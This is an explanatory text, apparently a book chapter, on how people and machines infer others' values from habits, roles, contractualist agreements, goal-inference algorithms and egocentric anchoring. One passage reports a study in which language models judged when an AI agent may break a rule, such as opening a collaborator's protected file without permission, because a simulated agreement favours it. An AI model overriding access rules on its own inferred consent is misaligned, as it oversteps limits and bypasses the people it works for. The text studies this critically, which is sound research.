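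When participants learned that the commuter had stuck to the old route, many cited habit. Their written explanations used words such as "routine" or "autopilot" in 43% of cases after two trips and 57% after eight. In two follow-up experiments, participants imagined between 5 and 100 days of commuting. When the question mentioned habit, their estimate of the chance that the commuter would miss the shortcut rose with the number of days, levelling off at around one-half. When it didn't, the number of days made almost no difference. People understand habits but seem to need a reminder to consider them when predicting someone's route.

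They need less of one for small routine movements. In another experiment, a new employee hears that his office door jams if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if the knobs in his home turned clockwise. If they turned counter-clockwise, it was 41, so participants leaned slightly towards expecting him to follow habit despite the warning. In a later version, this second average fell to 33 if he was in a rush and rose to 64 if he hesitated first.

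Observers also judge people less harshly when they see that a habit could explain the action. Some participants read that the employee had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a co-worker in the office all day. They rated his blame at 48 out of 100 if he had the matching habit from home and 69 if he didn't. One participant wrote that the man without the habit "seemed to do it just for spite". Nobody measured what participants thought the employee valued in general, but the remark shows how an observer who overlooks a habit could infer malice.

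The opposite error is to mistake a considered choice for a habit. A client who compares fares every month and keeps choosing the same airline makes the same bookings as a client who chooses it out of habit. If the airline raises its prices, only the client who compares fares will switch, so an agent who assumes habit and rebooks the old airline will be wrong about that client.

### Predicting from a role

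Jara-Ettinger and Dunham (2025) argue in *The Institutional Stance* that people have two basic and equally powerful ways of understanding one another. With a *mentalistic stance*, an observer explains behaviour by beliefs and desires. With an *institutional stance*, the observer sees a structure of interlocking roles, each with its own rules, and expects whoever fills a role to do what it requires. For example, a plane passenger expects the person in uniform to check the seat belts, without considering what that person wants.

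Jara-Ettinger and Dunham propose that the mind has something like a grammar for such structures. Just as a grammar lets speakers build new sentences from familiar parts, this one would let people quickly understand a new club or workplace by combining familiar kinds of role. They argue that the ability appears early in childhood and that other social species have only its precursors.

Some behaviour makes little sense without roles. Noyes, Keil and Dunham, in *Institutional Actors*, point out that people can officiate at weddings only because the institution of marriage exists. If a guest says the officiant's words with the same beliefs and good intentions, the couple is not married.

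Roles save so much work because one description covers everyone who holds the job. The observer needs no list of candidate goals for each flight attendant and no simulated plans. The price is that the observer learns almost nothing about the individual. If a role makes someone do $a$ whatever they value, then $P(a \mid R, s)$ is the same for every reward function $R$. It cancels out of Bayes' rule, and the posterior equals the prior:

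$$P(R \mid a, s) = P(R)$$

Real roles constrain people only partly. Suppose a flight attendant who likes passengers smiles at them with probability 0.95, and one who dislikes them does so with probability 0.90. A smile then multiplies the odds that the attendant likes passengers by only 1.06, while a missing smile doubles the odds of dislike. An observer therefore learns most about someone's values from what they do when the role leaves them a choice or when they break its rules.

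Prediction from roles fails in those same places. A hospital's rules may set the order in which a triage nurse sees patients, but not what the nurse says to a frightened one. Observers can also assign the wrong role. A travel agent who classes a freelancer as a "business traveller" will expect an employer to pay for flexibility, when the freelancer pays for every ticket. Even from the right role, an observer learns what someone has to do but little about what they would like to happen, since a judge who imposes a mandatory sentence may think the law is cruel.

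### Agreements among many people

Many decisions affect several people who want different things. If twenty neighbours can hear the same party, an observer who wants to respect all their values has to infer twenty reward functions and then find a way to combine them. If each inference took as much search as the Block Words example, the twenty inferences would take 16 million steps, not counting the work of resolving conflicts between the neighbours.

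*Contractualism* is a family of moral theories on which the right arrangement is the one the affected parties would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine, Chater and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-rational contractualism*, turn this idea into a theory of human psychology. They propose that people look for mutually beneficial agreements but can't negotiate every encounter, so they rely on approximations such as weighing everyone's welfare or following moral rules. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, recommend the same approach for AI systems whose decisions affect many people.

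By a contract they mean an agreement that people enter freely, without deception or coercion, because each expects to do better than with their best alternative. An observer can approximate one by simplifying the negotiation, by simplifying what it is about, or both:

| What the parties settle | People actually bargain | The observer simulates a bargain | The observer reuses an old result |
|---|---|---|---|
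| This one case | Negotiation on the spot | Virtual bargaining | Precedent |
| How much weight each person's welfare gets | A public health body sets weights | Implied valuation | Stored weights |
| A rule for all similar cases | A legislature passes a law | Universalization | Fixed rule |

In *virtual bargaining*, the observer imagines what each party would bring to a negotiation and what they would agree on. *Implied valuation* means asking how much an action would suggest to someone that their welfare matters. For instance, a friend left waiting for an hour may conclude that their welfare matters little. *Universalization* means imagining that everybody followed a proposed rule and checking whether the result would be acceptable. Precedent is already common in AI, since developers train models on cases that people have judged.

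The methods in the upper left of the table take the most computation, and those in the lower right take the least. Simulated bargaining avoids the need for a meeting, but the observer still has to infer what everybody wants. Only the methods in the right-hand column avoid that inference, and they do so by relying on people who made it earlier. A fixed rule therefore reflects the wants and circumstances of the people who agreed to it.

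Someone who knows where a rule came from can often tell when it stops applying. Levine and colleagues give the example of a sign reading "emergency vehicles only". An ordinary car bringing medical staff may reasonably drive past it, but an ambulance driver visiting a friend may not. The sign no longer matters once the emergency is over. An observer who can fall back on simulating the agreement behind the sign can handle all these cases, and can replace the rule if it no longer fits.

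### A noise rule on New Year's Eve

To choose among the methods, Levine and colleagues need a measure of how good an agreement is. They borrow one from the mathematician John Nash, which multiplies together the gains $\Delta u_i$ that each of the $N$ people makes compared with having no agreement. The observer then picks the method $m$ with the best expected result $x_m$ after subtracting its cost $C$, which is the same trade-off that governs how long to think:

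$$\max_{m} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

The cost includes computation, the effort of storing rules, and the trouble of asking people what they want.

Levine and colleagues describe a town that bans noise after 10 p.m. On New Year's Eve, someone throws a party and invites all the neighbours, who agree to let it run late. A police officer who doesn't know about the agreement would reasonably shut the party down, even though everyone the rule protects would prefer it to continue.

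Suppose the officer suspects there might be such an agreement. If there is, the host gains 4 from a late party, one neighbour gains 2 and the other gains 1, so the product of their gains is 8. Enforcing the rule gains nothing and takes no effort. Simulating what the neighbours would say takes 1 unit of effort, and knocking on both doors takes 3. The chance that everybody is happy with the noise is 0.05 on an ordinary Tuesday and 0.5 on New Year's Eve. If the officer finds no agreement, the party ends.

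| Method | Tuesday | New Year's Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Enforce the rule | 0 | 0 |
| Simulate an agreement, without error | −0.6 | 3 |
| Ask both neighbours | −2.6 | 1 |

On Tuesday the officer should follow the rule. On New Year's Eve the officer should simulate, provided the simulation is accurate. But suppose the only reason for a lack of agreement is that the second neighbour has an early shift and would lose 3. A late party then has a product of $4 \times 2 \times (-3) = -24$. If the simulation mistakes that neighbour's refusal for consent with probability $f$, its value on New Year's Eve drops to $3 - 12f$. The officer should knock on the doors once $f$ exceeds one in six.

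The formula has problems that this example avoids. If both neighbours were worse off, the two negative numbers would multiply to a positive one, and the party would look like an excellent deal. A contract must by definition benefit everyone, which rules this out, but the formula needs that as an extra condition. The formula also depends on the choice of units. Nash's method gives the same agreement whether an observer scores a neighbour's happiness out of 10 or out of 100, but once the observer subtracts the effort of using a method, the larger scale makes every demanding method look more worthwhile. Levine and colleagues offer the formula as one possible formalisation and acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out the effort and accuracy of the various methods well enough to select the best one.

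### Prompting language models to choose a method

Levine and colleagues also tested whether language models could make such a choice when told to. They developed their prompts on 130 cases based on earlier research with people, then wrote 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as deciding whether to open a protected file on a shared drive when the research collaborator who owns it can't be reached.

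In the 120 easy cases, breaking a rule would bring a small benefit to the rule-breaker alone, so the rule and a simulated agreement give the same answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved, including the person it normally protects. The researchers wrote the answer key themselves. They gave DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, all models from 2025, four different prompts:

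- a minimal prompt that simply asked for a judgment;
- a prompt to find the relevant rules and apply them;
- a prompt to simulate a negotiation and choose what would benefit everyone most;
- a prompt to decide first, from how unusual the case was and how much was at stake, whether to apply rules or simulate a negotiation.

Models were nearly perfect on the easy cases with every prompt. On the hard ones, models that applied rules often failed, while models that simulated a negotiation were still nearly perfect. But those models produced the most text, even on the easy cases, where it made no difference. Models that chose their own method fell in between. They mostly applied rules to the easy cases and simulated a negotiation more often for the hard ones. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being allowed to choose.

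The success of simulated bargaining is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the outcome of a virtual bargain to define the right answer in the hard cases. The models reproduced reasoning that the researchers had in mind, and nobody asked real collaborators whether they would mind an AI system opening their files. The minimal prompt was also competitive, since it used very little text and was reasonably accurate, though noticeably worse on the hard cases. Levine and colleagues say that further work should use a wider range of cases that reflect what AI agents really encounter, and should check whether the extra text causes the extra accuracy.

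### Objections from the commentaries

In June 2026, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the psychological theory. *Justice, egocentrism, and resource-rational contractualism* (Mullen and Bauman, 2026) is the most damaging to the hope of saving effort by simulating agreements. It cites negotiation research showing that people overestimate how fair their own position is and how far others will agree with them. People still misunderstand the other side even after negotiating. Someone who only imagines the negotiation will probably do no better, and their errors will lean towards what they already wanted. In the party example, $f$ would be highest when the host is the one simulating the neighbours.

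Mullen and Bauman also argue that the theory neglects procedure. People often accept an outcome they dislike if they had a fair say in it, and without a say they may resent even an outcome they would have chosen. A neighbour who would gladly have agreed to the party can still object that nobody asked, and even an accurate simulation can't fix that. Levine and colleagues do include actual bargaining in their account, and regard it as crucial for new situations that involve many people and need a definite agreement. That answers part of the objection, but the observer must still decide when a case is new enough to justify asking.

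Mullen and Bauman also raise the problem of unequal power. What people would agree to depends on what happens if they refuse, so a simulated bargain between a landlord and a tenant with nowhere else to go will favour the landlord. Requiring that nobody be coerced helps only a little, because someone can be in a weak position without being coerced.

Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked people about two scenarios whose outcomes bargaining theory recommends. More than 80% of participants called the outcome immoral in one scenario, and "immoral" was also the most common answer in the other. This counts against Nash's formula as a description of what people think is right. Levine and colleagues can switch to a different standard, and their paper on AI lists several, including the arrangement that nobody could reasonably reject. But switching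 makes the theory harder to test, since an observer needs to know which standard applies before predicting anything.

Animals and people not yet born have interests that matter, but they can't bargain. According to Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, resource-rational contractualism has trouble explaining many ordinary moral judgments about them. Although an observer could appoint an imaginary spokesperson for a cow or for people in the 22nd century, each side of a contract gains from the other's cooperation, and people alive in 2150 can't withhold cooperation from anyone now.

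The remaining objections concern the idea that people choose a method by weighing effort against accuracy. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) argues that computational capacity alone does not determine which moral process people use, partly because simple, automatic judgments continue to influence decisions. In *What is Morality for?*, Lieder, Cheung and Maier accept that people weigh effort against accuracy but question what the shortcuts aim for. They suggest that the same approach could explain rules as shortcuts to the best overall consequences, or to a mixture of moral aims. Levine and colleagues make a similar concession in their paper on AI, inviting researchers who favour other moral aims to build their own shortcuts.

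*Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), the published response to the commentaries, credits them with clarifying the theory's limitations and uses them to revise it. The dispute over targets affects what an observer would do in practice. An observer who aims at the greatest total benefit would let the party continue whenever the host's gain outweighed the neighbours' losses, while one who aims at agreement would have to find something to offer the neighbour with the early shift.

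## Narrowing the list of values a person might hold

An observer working out what someone wants needs candidate values to compare. A travel agent can't test ten million reward functions against a client's bookings, but can test four or five things that travellers often care about. This avoids nearly all the work, but under Bayes' rule the agent can only divide belief among the candidates on the list. A value the agent never thought of has a probability of zero, and no number of bookings can raise it.

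### Proposing goals and checking them

People often get their candidates from familiar patterns. Someone who sees a friend boil a kettle thinks of tea, because the two usually go together. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built this kind of guessing into a *particle filter*, an algorithm that keeps a few weighted hypotheses and updates them as observations arrive. It extends an earlier plan-search algorithm that needed a fixed list of goals. In Block Words, the block-stacking game, the filter repeats four steps as the actions come in:

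1. Propose a few words. A small statistical model of English spelling completes the tower that the last action changed. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, the filter assumes the person was digging for a block underneath and tries to complete a word with that block.
2. Simulate how a sensible person would stack each proposed word, within a limited budget of search.
3. Reweight every word by how well its simulated plan predicts the actions.
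4. Resample, which means drawing a few words in proportion to their weights, merging duplicates and dropping the rest.

A newly proposed word $g$ gets the weight

$$w(g) = \frac{P(g)\,P(\text{actions so far} \mid g)}{Q(g)}$$

where $Q(g)$ is the probability that the spelling model proposes $g$. Dividing by $Q(g)$ stops a word from gaining an advantage just because it comes to mind easily.

Suppose someone completes a tower that reads "ink" from top to bottom, and a p on the table brings the word "pink" to mind. Then the person puts a t on top of the p. Going by the letters alone, "pink" is still a good guess, but someone who wanted to spell it would have put the p on the tower instead of covering it.

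As a rough numerical example, suppose the t had been on a w, and the observer gives "pink" and "wink" equal weight. The table shows how many moves each word would take in total if the first move were the one in the left column.

| Next move | Total for "pink" | Total for "wink" |
|---|---|---|
| Put p on the tower | 1 | 4 |
| Put t on p | 3 | 2 |
| Put t on the table | 2 | 2 |

If these are the only moves and $\beta$ is 1, Boltzmann rationality gives "put t on p" a probability of 0.09 for someone spelling "pink" and 0.47 for someone spelling "wink". After this move, the weight of "pink" falls from 0.5 to 0.16. If the filter then draws two words, "pink" drops off the list about 70% of the time.

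### How people guessed in Block Words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had 100 people in the United States play the game. Each person saw eight of the 16 scenarios. The video paused at several points, when participants could add as many guesses as they liked and delete earlier ones. They knew only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters, and the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 such words. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses on the list, which discouraged long lists.

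The researchers compared people's guesses with three methods: the particle filter, exact inference over every possible word, and guessing from the letters without any simulated plans. They measured similarity by *intersection over union*. If $h(g)$ is the average probability that people gave to word $g$, and $m(g)$ is the model's, then

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_g \min(h(g), m(g))}{\sum_g \max(h(g), m(g))}$$

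For example, suppose people's beliefs put a probability of 0.5 on each of "pink" and "wink", while a model puts 0.5 on each of "pink" and "link". Adding up the smaller value for each word gives 0.5, and adding up the larger gives 1.5, so the overlap is one-third. The score ranges from 0, when the two distributions share no words, to 1, when they are identical. A correlation would be misleading here because two lists would look similar merely for leaving out the same hundreds of words.

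| Compared with people's guesses | Overlap | Belief in common (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Particle filter keeping two words | 0.35 | 52% |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 47% |
| Guessing from letters alone | 0.30 to 0.32 | 46 to 48% |
| Other people | 0.44 | 61% |

The filter's lead is small, and its overlap with people is still well below the overlap between two groups of people. The researchers tuned the models to maximise their overlap with people, and the filter had more settings to tune than exact inference. They also excluded 139 of the 800 responses because the participant added guesses but never removed any. Since the filter prunes its list, excluding these responses probably made people look more like the filter.

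Individual scenarios are more convincing. In one, someone puts an m on an f, which makes "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People reached this conclusion, and both methods that simulate plans gave the same result, but the letter-based method did not. So people seem to check their guesses against what a sensible person would do.

The filter also runs much faster than exact inference. With two words, it took 0.08 seconds per action on a laptop, compared with 7.3 seconds for exact inference, and gave the true word an average probability of 0.18, compared with 0.15. A rougher method can beat exact inference if the assumptions about how people choose and stack words are slightly off. Keeping 50 words instead of two made the filter no more accurate on average, but reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.22 to 0.05. An observer who keeps only two candidates can therefore be badly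 wrong in a single case, despite doing well on average.

### Garden paths and missing words

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed some scenarios to mislead observers at first, as the opening words of a garden-path sentence mislead readers. The first few moves seem to spell one word but only clear the way for another. In one scenario, both people and the two-word filter still strongly favoured "atom" and "custom" after eight moves because of how the stacking had begun. Exact inference was much less certain early on. People also held on to their first ideas longer than filters with more particles, which propose new words at every step. This suggests that people look for new candidates only occasionally.

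In another scenario the true word was "chump", and the moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely. Most people did not think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step, while exact inference had given it a noticeable probability by the tenth. Exact inference also gave "chump" a low probability at first because the word is uncommon, but it could raise that probability as evidence came in, which is impossible for a word missing from the list.

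These mistakes about goals end when the tower is finished, but mistakes about values can last much longer because nobody ever shows the travel agent the right answer. An agent who decided early that a client "values money" may explain away each expensive booking as an exception.

Even so, checking guesses is not always worthwhile. Guessing from letters alone took 0.0004 seconds per action and gave the true word an average probability of about 0.145. Checking raised this probability by roughly 0.03 and took another 0.08 seconds. By these figures, an observer does better to skip the check if each second of delay loses more than about 40% of the value of a right answer. Participants apparently found checking worthwhile, since they earned more than any version of the letter-based method in scenarios where the letters suggested irrational words. When the observer is guessing at values, though,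 the familiar patterns include stereotypes, so someone who skips the check will tend to misread the same kinds of people repeatedly.

### Robots with a fixed list of features

Engineers usually write a robot's list of candidates in advance. They choose a few *features*, measurable aspects of a task such as speed or distance from a table, and represent what the person wants as a weighted sum of them:

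$$R_\theta = \theta_1 \phi_1 + \theta_2 \phi_2 + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d$$

The robot then only has to learn the weights $\theta$. But the person may care about something that isn't among the features, in which case every candidate on the list is wrong. This is called *hypothesis-space misspecification*. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies what a robot learns when this happens.

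In one example, a robot arm carries a cup to a table at a bad angle, and a person pushes the arm to keep the cup upright. The robot has a feature for the cup's height above the table but none for its angle. Each push also accidentally moves the cup slightly up or down. A standard robot attributes the push to height, the only feature it has, and revises its estimate of how much the person cares about height. Its movements become jerky, and the person has to correct things that were fine before.

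To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues estimate $\beta$, the reliability parameter in Boltzmann rationality, instead of fixing it beforehand as engineers usually do. For example, a traveller might care only about legroom, while the travel agent's list contains only money and time. Over ten bookings, the roomier seat is on the cheap flight five times and on the fast flight five times. Whichever explanation the agent tries, half the bookings look like mistakes, so the best-fitting $\beta$ is zero. If $\beta$ is low under every candidate, either the traveller chooses erratically or the list is missing something the traveller cares about.

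For a push on a robot arm, the estimate is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of directions in which the person can push, and $\lambda$ reflects how much people dislike effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so the two pushes nearly match and $\hat{\beta}$ is high. Someone trying to turn the cup upright uses a lot of force that doesn't change its height, so $\hat{\beta}$ is low. The robot uses $\hat{\beta}$ to work out how likely it is that the push concerned a listed feature. It learns fully from the push if that probability is one and ignores the push if it is zero.

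Twelve people tried both kinds of robot on four tasks. When the relevant feature was missing, the robots that estimated $\beta$ ended up significantly closer to the movement the person was supposed to teach. When the feature was on the list, the two kinds did not differ significantly. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the robots that estimated $\beta$, but didn't rate them significantly higher for understanding or completing the task. The method can stop a robot from learning the wrong lesson, but it doesn't teach the robot the missing feature, such as whether a cup is upright.

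A separate experiment showed how the warning can fail. The robot's list held efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. Twelve people guided the arm to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal that was not on the list, and the robot correctly had low confidence in every explanation. But when the people started from a different position, some of their routes also happened to avoid the laptop, and from such a route the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop.

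The travel agent would make the same mistake if the roomier seat were always on the fast flight. Ten bookings would then favour "values time" over "values money" by about 22,000 to 1, and nothing in them would reveal the error. More bookings of the same kind would only make the agent more confident in the wrong answer. The agent could discover the error only by seeing the client choose between a fast, cramped flight and a slow, roomy one.

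Low confidence can also be a false alarm. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The best path under the robot's formula dropped straight down and then ran along the tabletop, so single demonstrations looked like poor attempts even though the feature was on the list. The method cannot distinguish a missing value from a wrong assumption about how people act. A longer list does not solve the problem either, because more candidates make it easier for a wrong one to fit. The robot then needs more varied evidence to notice that something is missing.

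Work from 2026 tries to get more help from the person. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) estimates a separate $\beta$ for each feature, so a robot can be sure that someone cares about speed but unsure about the laptop. It also tells the person in plain language what it has inferred. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot detects which features the person's input left unclear and asks about those, though it still assumes someone has supplied a list of candidate features. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), demonstrations set the weights while spoken corrections change the features themselves. This division makes sense because a phrase like "keep it upright" names the missing feature directly, whereas a robot without that feature could fail to identify it even after a hundred pushes.

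### Language models as a source of candidates

A language model can write a new list for each situation. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used one to propose goals for a particle filter. A person steers a robot arm with a joystick. The language model reads a description of the scene and suggests goals such as "open the oven". The filter then gives more weight to goals whose required movements better match the direction the person is steering.

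To decide when the list is long enough, they use an estimate of *coverage*, the chance that the next suggestion will repeat one the model has already made:

$$\hat{C} = 1 - \frac{f_1}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of suggestions so far, and $f_1$ is the number of goals suggested exactly once. If two goals have come up only once in 40 suggestions, coverage is 0.95, the level at which the system stops. It then generally discards the goals that came up once. The robot helps only when a single goal has a weight above 0.8, and it leaves the person in full control if no goal fits the steering.

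Eleven of the 12 users preferred it to direct control and to two other assistance systems. Users finished tasks about as fast as with direct control but spent less time steering. One of the other systems committed to a single guess at a time, and users complained that it kept interrupting them with wrong guesses.

The stopping rule shows whether the language model has stopped producing new suggestions, not whether the person's goal is on the list. The system discards rare suggestions, such as a household equivalent of "chump" that the model produces once in 40 tries. Giving control back when nothing fits is an important safeguard, but it has the same weakness as a confidence estimate: a wrong goal can fit the person's early movements. Someone reaching for a sponge to throw it away moves at first like someone who wants to wash a plate.

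Another option is to ask. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a kitchen robot that takes a vague request, such as a quick Italian dinner, and watches the cook to narrow down the dish. A language model keeps updating the list of dishes. The robot asks a question when

$$-\sum_g p(g)\log p(g) > C \log n$$

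The left side is the *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. On the right, $n$ is the number of dishes on the list, and $C$ reflects how disruptive a question would be, which is high just after a question and falls with time. With four equally likely dishes, the robot asks whenever $C$ is below 1. If one dish has a probability of 0.85 and the others 0.05 each, it asks only when $C$ is below about 0.42. In cooking tasks, the robot made significantly fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions or only language. But entropy measures uncertainty among the dishes on the list, so a robot that is confident in the wrong dish won't ask.

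An observer that proposes the right candidate can still infer the wrong values if it weighs the candidates badly. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham had the 2024 model GPT-4o write 20 hypotheses about a person's taste in food. The person passes an open Chinese restaurant, finds the Japanese one closed and goes back to the Chinese one, although a Mexican restaurant is also open. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican.

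When GPT-4o judged the 20 hypotheses directly, it gave this one a probability of 1.2%. Gelpí and colleagues then had it estimate only how likely each move was under each hypothesis, and combined the estimates with Bayes' rule. The probability rose to 48.4%. Both methods used the same list, so the whole improvement came from how the hypotheses were weighed. Newer models may need less help with this. *AutoToM* (2025) presents a similar system that removes unlikely hypotheses before the main calculation. This saves computation, but the system can discard the right hypothesis if its first rough estimates are wrong.

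### Searching for programs

Language models can write computer programs that capture instructions too detailed for a short label like "open the oven", such as "put the utensils in the pot upright, in order of size". In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025), a robot watches one to three demonstrations, and a model that handles both images and text proposes short programs that might describe what the demonstrator intended. Each program turns a scene into a set of goals and constraints. A planner scores the programs, and the model uses the scores to revise them over several rounds.

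The score depends partly on what else the demonstrator could have done. A detour suggests an extra goal only if a more direct route was available. Programs also score higher if they explain details that would otherwise be coincidences. Suppose only one in 20 sensible ways of putting a mug on a coaster keeps it upright. If the demonstrator keeps it upright, "put it on the coaster and keep it upright" gains a factor of about 20 over "put it on the coaster". After three such demonstrations, the factor is about 8,000. This helps the robot notice constraints that nobody mentioned, but it can also lead the robot to mistake a demonstrator's habit for a requirement.

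Zandonati and colleagues tested the method on 35 simulated tasks and four long tasks with a real robot arm. In simulated tasks that were mainly about where to put objects, the robot did the right thing in new scenes 59% of the time after three demonstrations, compared with 22% when the model revised its programs without the planner's scores. On the real robot, the model found the right program for three of the four tasks after one demonstration, but for none of them without the scores. The robot planned the right behaviour in new scenes less often, 42% of the time after one demonstration and 57% after three, partly because cluttered scenes are hard to plan for. The fourth task remained unsolved after three demonstrations, possibly because the model never proposed the right program.

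Programs can also describe behaviour without mentioning goals. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programs for routines such as patrolling a border or carrying toys to chairs, and weighted each program by how well it predicted the actions seen so far. Their method was up to 50% more accurate than competing ones, and it predicted people's moves in a simple grid world about as well as other people did. This suits an observer who only needs to know what someone will do next. But a program for carrying toys to chairs doesn't explain why the person carries them there, so it won't help much in predicting what they will do if the chairs are removed.

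Keeping several programs can make up for a poor first choice. In the simulated tasks, the right program ranked in the top five as often as people described the task correctly on their first attempt. But the robot acts only on its top-ranked program. Zandonati and colleagues suggest using the remaining uncertainty to make teaching interactive. A robot unsure whether "upright" or "in order of size" matters could then ask before it moves anything.

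## Assuming others know and want what the observer does

Even with a short list of candidate values, an observer has to work out what the person knows. The student looking for lunch walked behind the building because he didn't know which truck was there. An observer who assumes the student shares the observer's knowledge has only 1,000 combinations of desires and beliefs to compare instead of 10,000. But if that observer can see the Lebanese truck from the start, the student's detour looks pointless. The observer will treat it as noise and conclude that the student likes Korean food best, even though the detour was the main evidence that he was hoping for Mexican.

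*Projection* is using one's own knowledge or desires as a stand-in for someone else's. People seldom project completely. They know that others see and want different things, and they adjust somewhat for this, but adjusting takes effort and they tend to stop too soon.

### Correcting from one's own view

Few people know when George Washington became president of the United States. They know that the country declared independence in 1776, so they start there and move to later years until they reach one that sounds right. Psychologists call this *anchoring and adjustment*. In *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) proposed that people judge what others think in the same way, by starting from their own view and adjusting it.

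In one of their experiments, 96 students read about a man called Tom and then heard a message he had left on a friend's answering machine. In one story, Tom sees a comedian and tells the friend the show was hilarious. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he hated it, so the same words sounded sincere to the first group and sarcastic to the second. The students had to say whether the friend, who knew neither version, would hear sarcasm. Half of them had only three seconds to answer.

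| Students had read that the event went | Hurried: "sarcastic" | Unhurried: "sarcastic" |
|---|---|---|
| Badly | 66% | 50% |
| Well | 28% | 45% |

The private information moved the hurried students' answers by 38 percentage points, though it should have made no difference, since the friend didn't have it. Among students told to take their time, the gap was five points, too small to distinguish from chance. Hurried students also took an average of 1.01 seconds to answer that the friend would hear the message differently from them, but only 0.82 seconds to answer that the friend would hear it the same way, as one would expect if disagreement requires an extra step.

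A financial incentive also made guesses more accurate. Epley and colleagues gave 61 students two colas, told them which was Coke and which was Pepsi, and asked what percentage of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. In an earlier test, uninformed tasters had been right half the time. Students with no incentive guessed 64.8%, while those who could win a $50 gift certificate for the most accurate guess said 54.4%.

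To find out where the correction stops, the researchers asked some students to estimate how many of 100 readers would take an ambiguous e-mail as sincere, and asked others for the lowest and highest numbers they found plausible. Students who knew the e-mail was sarcastic estimated 61 on average, near the bottom of the plausible range of 59 to 73, while those who knew it was sincere estimated 78, at the top of a range of 64 to 78. Both groups apparently moved away from their own reading of the e-mail until they reached the first number they could accept. Under time pressure, the averages were 44 and 83, outside the ranges that other hurried students gave.

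This result is some evidence for anchoring over a rival account, in which people consider both perspectives at once and give their own too much weight. A weighted average should fall somewhere near the middle of the plausible range, but these answers fell at the edge. Eye-tracking studies support the rival account, because listeners sometimes take a speaker's view into account from the first moments, when anchoring predicts that they should be most self-centred. Each account may describe some situations. For an observer with little time, both predict much the same error, a guess too close to the observer's own view.

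All these experiments test judgments about how other people would hear, taste or read something, not inferences about their values. But Epley and colleagues point out how one error can lead to the other. Someone who has already allowed for another person's situation will think they have fully accounted for it. If the other person still behaves unexpectedly, the remaining difference looks like a fault of character: the buyer is greedy, the student is lazy, or the partner doesn't care.

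### Why stopping early can be optimal

Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues showed in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018) that a limited mind has good reason not to finish the correction. In their model, the mind starts from an anchor and repeatedly considers a small change to its current guess, which it accepts more readily if the new guess is more plausible, so the guess drifts from the anchor towards plausible values. The first few changes remove most of the error and later ones remove less and less, but each takes the same amount of time. Eventually another change would improve the guess too little to justify the time it takes, so it makes sense to stop.

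Suppose a travel agent would pay $300 extra for a direct flight and wants to know what a client would pay. The client would pay $100, and the agent knows enough about the client to work this out with unlimited time to think. Each adjustment from the agent's own $300 halves the remaining error. The agent loses a dollar for every dollar of error, and each adjustment takes time worth $10 on a quiet day and $30 on a busy one.

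| Adjustments | Error left | Total loss, quiet day | Total loss, busy day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 | $100 | $110 | $130 |
| 2 | $50 | $70 | $110 |
| 3 | $25 | $55 | $115 |
| 4 | $12.50 | $52.50 | $132.50 |
| 5 | $6.25 | $56.25 | $156.25 |

On a quiet day the agent should stop after four adjustments and guess $112.50. On a busy day it should stop after two and guess $150. A colleague who would pay nothing for a direct flight starts $100 below the truth and, on a quiet day, should stop after three adjustments and guess $87.50. Both agents think for exactly as long as is worthwhile, but the first guesses too high and the second too low. Each will err in the same direction about the next client, so averaging over many clients doesn't help either of them, though averaging the two agents' guesses would.

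The model predicts a larger error under time pressure and a smaller one when accuracy is rewarded, as Epley and colleagues found. But it was built for numerical estimates, and the halving in the example is only an assumption. If a person's first adjustment would help little because they have no idea how the client differs from them, making no adjustment may be best.

### When one's own preference is good evidence

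An observer's own preferences are a convenient starting point for guessing what others want, and they are also evidence. People who like something tend to give higher estimates of its popularity than people who dislike it. Psychologists named this the *false consensus effect* because they assumed it was a mistake. The psychologist Robyn Dawes objected in 1989 that the difference by itself doesn't show a mistake, since a person's own preference is a sample of one from the population, which is better than no sample.

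Suppose the agent has no idea how many travellers prefer aisle seats and regards every percentage as equally likely. If $s$ out of $n$ people turn out to prefer the aisle, Bayes' rule gives the next person a probability of

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

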